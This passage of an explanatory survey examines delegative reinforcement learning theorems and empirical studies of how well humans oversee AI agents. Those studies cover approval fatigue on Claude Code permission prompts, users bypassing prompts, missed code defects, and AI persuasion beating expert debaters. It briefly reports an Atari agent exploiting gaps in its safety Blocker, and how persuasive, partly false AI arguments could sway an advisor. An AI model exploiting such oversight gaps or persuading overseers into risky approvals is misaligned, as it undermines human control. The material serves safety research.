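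A late answer can also be dangerous, since the advisor's action is safe in the state they saw but may not be safe in the state where it takes effect. Suppose the agent asks for help at step five of the ten-step machine and presses the return button while it waits. The advisor correctly gives the letter for step five, but the machine is back at step one when the answer arrives. If the software presses that letter at once, it wrecks the machine half the time.

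The remedy is to separate the advice from the action. The agent can record the letter the advisor chose at step five, re-enter the first four letters and then press the recorded letter. But this is a different protocol from ⊥, which carries out the advisor's choice immediately.

### A fixed number of questions, or a price for each

If the advisor will answer only k questions, the toy agent has a probability of (1 − ε)^k of using them all without seeing the good action. For ε = 0.01, this probability is 37 percent with 100 questions, 5 percent with 300 and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. If it does run out this way, the agent can rest forever or gamble on A or B, and either way its regret is about 0.5 on average. A budget of 100 questions therefore leaves an average regret of at least 0.18, however long the horizon.

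For regret to vanish, the budget has to grow with the horizon. In the toy problem, a budget proportional to the logarithm of the horizon is enough, because every 230 extra questions make failure ten times less likely.

A fixed penalty for each question is a milder limit, because an agent that accepts the penalty always gets an answer. Kosoy remarks that such a penalty is easy to add to the theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where it would add regret of order H^(−1/3) at horizon H. Neither *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* nor the 2019 paper includes a penalty, but its effect would also shrink to zero there as the horizon grows. In the toy problem at a horizon of 10,000, a penalty equal to one round's best reward would add about 0.01 to regret. Asking would stop being worthwhile once the penalty reached about 50 times that reward.

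### How many requests, and when

A budget would be harmless if the designer could be sure the agent never needed more questions than it allowed. Inequality (24) of the 2019 paper comes close to providing this. Let D be the number of delegations in the agent's whole infinite run. For every limit K,

P(D > K) ≤ C · [Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + G/K], where G = [N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + m)³ / (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

and C, Ξ, N and m have the same meaning as in the regret bound.

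The term G/K comes from Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity exceeds K with probability at most its average divided by K. This bound is crude. In the toy problem, where the agent needs 100 requests on average, the bound on the chance that it needs more than 1,000 is 10 percent, while the true chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The other term does not shrink as K grows. It covers runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, and the proof does not rule out that the agent then delegates forever. For the toy problem at a horizon of 100 million rounds, with C set to 1, the bound is about 0.09 + 6,900/K, so it stays above about 9 percent however large the budget is.

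A longer horizon reduces the first term but increases G. If the designer wants the chance of exceeding the limit to fall as fast as the regret bound, K has to grow with the square root of the horizon rather than its fourth root, which is still a share of all rounds that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

The inequality also does not restrict when the requests come. In the toy problem, they all come at the start. In a comment below the 2017 post, Kosoy explains that a similar example shows the same pattern only because it has a single state outside the trap.

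Suppose instead that there are ten rooms, each with its own independent A and B, and that the door to the next room opens once in 100,000 rounds on average. The agent can't learn about a room before it gets there, and it needs about 100 requests in each. It therefore makes about 1,000 requests in roughly a million rounds, or one per thousand rounds. But the requests come in ten bursts, most of them at unpredictable times, so the advisor has to stay on call for the whole period. The delegation bound limits how much the advisor has to do, but not how long they have to be ready. How quickly and attentively real people respond after a long quiet spell is a separate empirical question.

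### An advisor who leaves for good

If the toy advisor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving permanently in each round, there is about a 9 percent chance that they leave before taking the good action. The agent can then rest forever, with a regret of 0.5.

With ten rooms, an early departure does more harm. If the advisor leaves after the third room, the agent has to rest in the other seven. If resting is impossible, it has to guess seven times and has only a 1 in 128 chance of avoiding every trap.

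If the advisor leaves late enough, its departure hardly affects the agent's regret. Everything after ten horizons makes up about 0.005 percent of the agent's utility, so a trap at that point barely changes its regret. The trap might still matter to the people living with the agent at that time.

Finding a successor may not solve the problem, because even an honest and capable one may have unexpected habits, like the colleague who checked the other gauge.

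### Theorems about scarce helpers

Several recent models drop the assumption that help is always available, though most of them also drop the traps. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closest to modelling random absence. In it, several AI agents share one person, who is available in each period with a fixed, independent probability. The agents submit questions before they know whether the person is there, and the person answers at most one question per period. Meanwhile, an agent can search for the answer itself, work on other parts of its task or wait. If the toy agent had other useful work to do, it would lose less than 0.5 a round while it waited. But a task in the paper's model can only be unfinished or complete, so nothing the agent does can ruin it.

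In other models, the learner causes delays by asking too much. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers a stream of queries and can pass any of them to experts, who are always right but work through a queue. The system learns whether an answer was correct only after an expert has reviewed it, and it can't defer when the queue is full. The algorithm treats the language model as unreliable until reviews show otherwise, because a system that trusted it too early would stop asking and never discover the mistake. Its total regret over T rounds grows logarithmically if the language model's accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold for deferring. In the worst case, it grows roughly as √(KT) for K confidence levels.

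The best policy in this setting compares the expected loss from an error with the added congestion from another request. When the queue is full, it has to accept the language model's answer. That is reasonable when an error has a fixed penalty, but if some errors were traps, the agent would act without permission exactly when its advisors were busiest. A version for DRL would need a safe default for when the queue is full.

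*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) uses a default of this sort. Its algorithm provisionally keeps or removes each post on a social platform until it is reviewed, and the number of available reviewers varies over time. A wrong decision adds to the loss in each period, but only during the post's lifetime. Relying on the AI alone or on people alone gives an average regret at least proportional to the longest lifetime, ℓ. The algorithm reduces this to the order of √(Kℓ) for K types of post, if it knows how harmful each type tends to be. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy can achieve regret that grows more slowly with ℓ.

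In the classification setting of Dang and colleagues, the set of available experts can change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner sees who is available before it decides and can always classify the case itself, with a loss of at most 1 if it is wrong. Saketos and colleagues cite Reid and colleagues (2024) on deferral with a limit on total consultations. The mentor-query theorems of Plaut and colleagues are unusual in combining a limit on queries with irreversible harm.

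An absent person may also fail to provide the reward. Kosoy's agent sees a reward in every round, but in a monitored Markov decision process, a separate "monitor" determines which rewards the agent can see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists the conditions under which a basic method learns the rewards. The agent must be able to visit every combination of environment and monitor states infinitely often, which rules out traps, and it must have some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every state. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relaxes the last condition and defines the best worst-case behaviour when some rewards are never visible.

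The most radical approach is to do without a helper. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, motivate it by noting that a mentor may not always be available. Their agent receives a series of inputs and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The distance of an input from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Three further assumptions make learning possible:

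- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The existing policy does well at the origin.
- The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

The algorithm abstains on every input farther than ln T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes and commits within each cube until it has evidence that committing there does harm. Because rewards change gradually, a single mistake inside the region reduces the reward by at most about L ln T, which is small compared with T. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus the expected number of inputs that fall outside the region, where n is the number of input dimensions. The exponent rises from 2/3 with one dimension to 11/12 with ten, at which point learning is very slow.

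Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is not always enough. If every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes. Committing even once may result in a loss of about LT, while always abstaining may mean missing a reward of 1 in every round. The toy problem without an advisor presents the same dilemma, because the agent has no milder version of A or B to try first.

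DRL has no counterpart to this theorem or to the results on queues and changing groups of experts. The theorem does not cover Kosoy's traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model becomes tolerable if T is large enough, and they suggest studying inescapable trap states as an alternative.

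## How human overseers measure up

The relaxed versions of Kosoy's theorem describe the advisor by three numbers: the chance δ of a fatal slip, the chance ε of a good action, and the share q of rounds in which somebody answers. Experiments on people who supervise AI systems have measured something similar to each of these, mostly in 2026 and mostly with coding agents. The match is loose because the people in these experiments usually judge an action the AI has proposed or already taken, whereas a DRL advisor has to choose the action.

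### Four and a half hours of Atari

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in using human help to keep a learning agent out of traps. A person watched every frame while the agent played a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent was about to cause a "catastrophe", the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one. After about 4.5 hours, an image classifier called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over at full speed.

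The catastrophes were stand-ins for real ones: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The researchers deliberately chose ones that a person could avert at the last moment without any skill at the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the person and the Blocker together let none through. This doesn't establish the zero in Kosoy's safety clause, because the person overseeing Pong faced only about 120 attempted catastrophes in 20,000 frames. A perfect record on 120 attempts rules out only miss rates above about 2.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

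Road Runner went less well. The first Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, which let it replay the first level and score more points. The Blocker didn't classify that position as dangerous. Saunders and Sastry, who had done the overseeing themselves, then went through the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting labels. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames. With no oversight, the rate was 0.005.

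The paper doesn't count the overseers' misses separately. But the labels recorded the overseers' decisions, so wrong labels were mostly the overseers' mistakes, even if some were only needless blocks. A few minutes' worth of these mistakes accounted for most of the later deaths. In theory, the same thing happens when Kosoy's agent learns from a fallible advisor, because a system that acts on a person's judgement millions of times can repeat a rare error far more often than the person would.

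Human oversight also took a lot of time. The overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, and the agent attempted a catastrophe in one frame in 166, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, Saunders and colleagues estimated that oversight would take at least a year. They suggested letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar territory, which is close to what delegation does.

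### Catching an agent's mistakes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people do this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

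The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding a human reviewer after the check would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed.

People may do better in real work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was making the case for a change to its own product. Simon Willison, a developer outside the company, agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check still misses 11 percent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of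 those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The 13.6 percent figure is the chance of stopping a dangerous command once the agent has proposed it. The rate of harm also depends on how often agents propose such commands. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a user who saw 100 prompts a day and was as careless as the average tester would approve a dangerous command about once every 116 days.

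The decline from 17 to 5 percent is a separate problem for the theorem. Even if the agent's hypotheses allow for tiredness, ε and δ have to hold whether the advisor is fresh or tired.

People do better with fewer decisions and more time, though they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed every test in the other two but had a silent defect, such as a failure on an unusual input. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

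Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also went longer without typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Four of the six solutions were defective, so these programmers had more reason for suspicion than most people have at work. Their suspicion seems to have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

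*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Person and agent together still got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

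The results are more encouraging when a system asks for confirmation only at important moments. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users into unwanted choices. The supervisors almost always examined the agent's action when the system asked them to, for example before placing an order, though examining an action doesn't guarantee spotting what is wrong with it. Their attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they became less aware of the manipulation around it.

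### From error rates to traps

These figures mostly count errors that people overlooked in an AI's work, and most of those errors were easy to undo. None of the figures is an estimate of δ, which would require knowing first how often people slip when they choose an action themselves, and then how many of those slips are irreversible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a starting point for the second number. Anthropic had its model Claude classify about a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface. Claude judged 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For the first number, the following table simply assumes one slip in 100 decisions or one in 1,000. It shows the chance of at least one irreversible slip for the toy problem's 100 requests, and for the 8,300 that Kosoy's general inequality allows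 at a horizon of 100 million rounds:

| Slips per decision | Requests where a slip would be irreversible | Chance in 100 requests | Chance in 8,300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 percent | 0.08 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 49 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 10 percent | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | all | 63 percent | almost certain |

The lower two rows may be closer to DRL, because the agent delegates when it can't rule out that its intended action is a trap. Dangerous decisions are therefore probably far more common among its requests than in a random sample of actions. But most irreversible actions aren't traps. An email sent to the wrong customer can't be unsent, but the mistake rarely destroys a fixed share of all future value.

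Human error rates vary so widely that whether an overseer is reliable enough depends almost entirely on the job. An advisor who makes eight irreversible slips in 100,000 decisions would suit the threshold repair well if ε were 0.01. At one in 1,000, the repair still works in theory, but the toy agent would enter the trap in about 9 percent of runs. This calculation also treats slips as independent, whereas the testers' growing carelessness suggests that real slips cluster late in a long session.

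### Right some of the time

The optimality clause requires much less than the safety clause, and on many tasks people easily meet it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which physicians and an AI system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians correctly diagnosed 22 percent from memory and 36 percent with textbooks and web searches, while the AI system correctly diagnosed 83 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians were right 47 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent.

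The physicians were generalists, but hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also didn't establish what would have happened to patients.

The physicians' 36 percent is an average over cases, while ε is a lower bound for every state. If physicians had a 36 percent chance on each case, ε would be 0.36, or 36 times that of the toy advisor, and an agent would need about three requests per case. If they always solved 36 percent of the cases and never solved the rest, ε would be 0, and the agent would wait forever on nearly two thirds of the cases. Physicians are presumably somewhere in between. The Python tasks suggest how much success can vary, since programmers fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest.

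In Kosoy's model, each request in a given state is a fresh draw from the advisor's policy, so an advisor who is right one time in a hundred will eventually give the right answer if asked often enough. But a doctor who has never heard of a disease won't name it no matter how many times the agent asks. Success rates across a group mostly reflect differences between people, so an agent with only one advisor can't match them by repeating its request.

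A designer could get around this by sending each request to a randomly chosen member of a panel. The panel's ε in a given state is then the average of its members' chances, so it may be enough for one doctor in a hundred to recognise the disease. Slips are averaged too. If one of a hundred members takes a trap action in a tenth of requests, the panel's δ is 0.001 even if the other 99 never do. Choosing only experts would presumably improve both numbers. Advanced programmers in the Python study fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

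The diagnosis figures may also understate how useful physicians would be to an agent that asks for one step at a time. If a diagnosis required getting ten equally difficult steps right, a 36 percent success rate would mean physicians got each step right about 90 percent of the time.

In some tasks the best action is one that no person would take. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change strangers' opinions in text chats. The first two experiments had 275 human persuaders, including world champion debaters. None of them had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

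Practice hardly helped the debaters. Forty-three of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old chats. Their effect rose by 1 point on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When the AI's replies were limited to human length and speed, however, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The debaters therefore seem to have been limited more by being unable to act as the machine does than by poorer judgement. If an action is a whole 294-word reply that has to arrive within a second, a human advisor's ε is 0. But if it is a single word and there is no time limit, a good debater might well choose each word of that reply some of the time. Whether the optimality clause holds could then depend on how the designer divides the task into actions.

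### Whether anyone is reading

Kosoy's model assumes that the advisor is always available, which is far from how people use coding agents day to day. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Full automatic approval also becomes more common with experience, rising from about 20 percent of sessions among newer users to over 40 percent among people who have run 750 sessions.

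A user who turns the prompts off has in effect chosen the worst of the defaults for an absent advisor, letting the agent do whatever it intended. But most of these users are still present. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well when mistakes are reversible, but to avoid a trap, the user would have to notice the danger before the agent acted.

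Requests from the agent are closer to delegation. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. However, on Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

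An inattentive answer can do more harm than no answer, because the agent treats it as evidence of what a sane advisor would do. If nobody responds and the default is safe, the agent learns nothing and loses a little time. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many click by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove this, since most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently do read some requests.

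How long an answer takes depends on what the advisor has to do. The studies above give three very different times, which the table multiplies by the same numbers of requests as before:

| Type of answer | Time per answer | 100 requests | 8,300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one frame of Pong | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | under 2 hours |
| Writing a short reply in a debate | 95 seconds | 2.6 hours | 5.5 working weeks |
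| Completing a programming task and fixing its silent defect | 10.8 minutes | 18 hours | 37 working weeks |

A working week here is 40 hours. The first row describes reactions to a danger visible on the screen, and the last includes time spent writing instructions for the agent, so neither is a typical response time for advice. But if careful answers take minutes, the environment has to pause for that long. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down even for reactions of under a second, and they concluded that human intervention can't work in inherently fast tasks.

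These times also leave out how long the advisor takes to return. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but as of January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch the screen for that long. Eight of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked and check on it later. Another participant said it was hard to follow the work again after missing a point. In interviews for the Python study, one participant admitted to scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

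### Arguments from a machine

In basic DRL the agent sends its advisor no arguments, so persuasion is a danger mainly in versions with a diary or some other channel for explanations. The chat experiments show how strong persuasion by an AI could be. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved their opinions about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and elite debaters moved them about 8 points more. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

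The effect also held for donations. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how likely an advisor is to be talked into a trap, because the participants were ordinary survey-takers who had no duty to refuse and faced no consequences for agreeing with a policy. A trained advisor who knew the subject might resist better, but probably not completely. Among participants who knew a relatively large amount about the issue, the AI still outdid human persuaders by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

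When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be reassuring if the advisor could revisit the decision, but not if they had already authorised something irreversible.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its output. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when limited to human length and speed. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. An advisor can't be expected to filter out the errors in an agent's case for its plan just by reading it.

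A diary containing only what the advisor might have written would presumably be of human length, and the advisor could take as long as they liked over it. The experiments suggest that this would remove most of the machine's advantage over a skilled human persuader. The advisor could still be swayed, because the limited AI matched the coached debaters, who moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

The form of an explanation also affects how well people catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work for people who had to judge whether its answer was right. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had interpreted them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. A diary is also an account of a process, so it may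 lead readers to the same mistake unless it sets out its assumptions separately.

In a final study with 12 people, the better format, an interface built around requirements and assumptions, helped participants find errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the older interface. These effect sizes are rough because there were so few participants, but the overconfidence matches what Dissanayake and colleagues found among programmers.

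### Acting instead of approving

In the toy problem, the risk can depend heavily on whether the human approves actions or takes them. Suppose the agent picks A or B at random and asks a reviewer for permission. If the reviewer is as careless as Anthropic's average tester, the agent enters the trap on its first proposal in 43 percent of runs, barely better than the 50 percent without review. If the same person instead acts as a DRL advisor and chooses the trap action once in 10,000 requests, the risk with an agent that uses a threshold is about 1 percent.

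The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but people plausibly do approve dangerous actions more often than they take them. A person can approve a bad action just by overlooking something, but they usually have to think of the action before they can take it. Someone who approves a command that deletes a database, because it is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, would seldom think of typing that command. Testing the same people in both roles with the same dangerous commands would be a fairly direct way to estimate δ, but none of the studies above did this.

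The experiments also gave people little reason to hold back. The programmers had to hand in a solution, the testers were in the middle of a job, and the benchmark scored the physicians on a final diagnosis. A DRL advisor, by contrast, can usually decline to do anything risky. The toy advisor rests in 99 rounds out of 100 and is still good enough, so a person who refuses whenever they are unsure could make a good advisor, but only where resting is safe.

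Where waiting is safe, an advisor can also take time and look things up. The physicians' score on hard cases rose from 22 to 36 percent when they used references, and the programmers who fixed silent defects spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed them. Neither comparison proves that more time would reduce fatal errors, and the programmers may have spent part of the extra time repairing the defects they found. But an advisor who gets only a hundred or so requests in total can take this kind of care.

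Two things may erode the advantage of acting over approving. First, an advisor who rarely has to act gets out of practice, and requests become rarer as DRL succeeds. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* already felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. Second, an advisor in 2026 is likely to have an AI assistant. If they pass the agent's request to the assistant and accept its suggestion, they are approving again, and the testers' 13.6 percent becomes relevant.

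## What comparable theorems ask of their helper

None of the people in these experiments could be relied on never to make a fatal mistake, and Kosoy's 2019 theorem guarantees nothing unless the advisor never makes one. Several other theorems about learners that ask for help don't require this. They allow a careless or mediocre helper, but they mostly guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the helper would.

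### Surviving as well as the mentor

Plaut and colleagues (2024) call the helper a mentor and treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding disaster in that round. The mentor has a fixed policy that assigns one action to each situation. When the agent asks for help, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people observe only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

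Regret over T rounds is the difference between two chances of survival:

regret = ∏ μ(xₜ, M(xₜ)) − ∏ μ(xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the situation in round t, aₜ is what the agent does, M(xₜ) is what the mentor would do, and μ is the chance of getting through the round. Both products run over the situations the agent meets. The aim is for the whole difference to shrink to zero as T grows, which is much stricter than a small average loss per round.

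The mentor need not be optimal, or even safe. Suppose the mentor's policy has a one in a billion risk of disaster per round. Over a million rounds, the mentor has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving, and the agent's chance is lower by at most the regret bound. Over ten billion rounds, the mentor has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving, and an agent that was certain to die would have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost certain to survive the whole run, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

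The theorem doesn't assume a safe mentor, but anyone who relies on it has to assume one. Unlike in the threshold version of DRL, the risk comes from the policy that the agent copies, so it recurs for as long as the agent runs.

### Learning from similar situations

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer beyond the situation in which it asked. Kosoy's agent does this with its list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues instead assume what they call local generalization. For some number L and any two situations x and x′,

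|μ(x, M(x)) − μ(x, M(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

In words, if the agent is in x and takes the action that the mentor chose in x′, its chance of survival changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The paper's example is an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L were 0.01 per millimetre, using the decision made for the other spot would add at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

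This assumption is strong when the environment has traps. If an action is always safe in one room and always fatal in another, and the mentor chooses correctly in both, the rooms must be at least 1/L apart. If two such rooms look almost identical, the description of the situation has to include whatever distinguishes them. The agent must be able to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or have the full description.

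Even with this assumption and a mentor who never fails, the agent must ask many questions in some environments. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

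For example, with a million rounds, 30,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, the agent asks no question in at least 29,000 sections and has to guess in each of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of disaster of only about 1 in 120,000, but the agent is wrong in nearly half of all rounds, so its overall chance of disaster is about 98 percent.

The agent therefore also has to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard ways to quantify how freely the policies in a class can fit arbitrary answers. Situations may arrive in any order if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must not be too concentrated in one region.

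Under these conditions, a simple algorithm works. The agent predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning method and checks how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which it saw the mentor choose that action. It acts on the prediction if the distance is small and asks the mentor otherwise. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

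### Earning as much as the mentor

The 2024 paper covers only survival, and it ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this question in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They now apply local generalization to next-state probabilities and allow an infinite state space.

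Regret in this paper is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, its regret therefore grows in every later round. If the mentor would have fallen in too, the trap adds no regret. In the toy problem, a mentor who always takes the good action teaches the agent to earn 1 a round, a mentor who always rests teaches it to rest, and a mentor who takes the trap action leads it into the trap. Regret is close to zero in all three cases. The theorem requires the mentor to give the same answer each time, so it doesn't cover the usual toy advisor, who takes the good action one time in a hundred.

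The agent doesn't use rewards, so a single run satisfies the bound for every reward function at once. This is useful if the designer isn't sure what the right rewards are. For the same reason, the agent can't detect when its mentor is doing badly.

Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As a share of T, both tend to zero, but slowly if n is large. With ten dimensions and all constants set to 1, a run of a million rounds needs about 530,000 questions, and the run would have to be about four million times longer to halve the share of rounds with a question. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the result is barely sublinear for large n and that it relies on perfect measurements of distance. They suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions considerably.

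### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives its agent a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history, and a countable list of policies that the mentor might have. The true world-model must be on the first list and the mentor's actual policy on the second, and the real rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The paper does not require a simple class of policies or a measure of distance.

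A number β below 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. Each round, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, then plans for the highest reward in the worst of them. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, weighted by their current probabilities. It asks when the mentor policy's value in that world-model exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

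The main result about reward is that, with probability 1,

lim inf (agent's value − mentor's value) ≥ 0

as time goes on, while the chance of asking falls to zero. Both values start from the agent's current situation, so if the mentor has led the agent into a trap, the comparison takes place inside the trap. The result also gives no rate, so it doesn't tell a designer how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

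The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of a particular false world-model. This model matches the true world until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. While E has not happened, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking it seriously and avoids E, even if nobody has told the agent what E is or that it is bad. If w_E is one in 10,000, β has to be 0.999999 for the bound on failure to be 1 percent.

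The guarantee allows the event E to happen when the mentor chooses the action, and it no longer applies to any event the mentor has already caused. It doesn't require the mentor to recognise a dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter note that people might overlook the danger in a complicated series of actions that they would never take by chance.

In a toy problem where the trap's reward is slightly above zero, the pessimistic agent rests at first, because A and B each look terrible in one of its two world-models. The usual advisor gets a reward of 0.505 a round, barely more than the 0.5 for resting, so the agent has little reason to ask. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, one of the paper's examples, the agent asks about once in 800 rounds. It then takes about 80,000 rounds on average to see the good action, compared with 100 for Kosoy's agent. After that, an agent with only these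 two world-models takes the good action every round and gets nearly twice the advisor's reward.

An agent with a mentor-level guarantee can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove this in one case, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But they have no general theorem about how much the agent outperforms its mentor.

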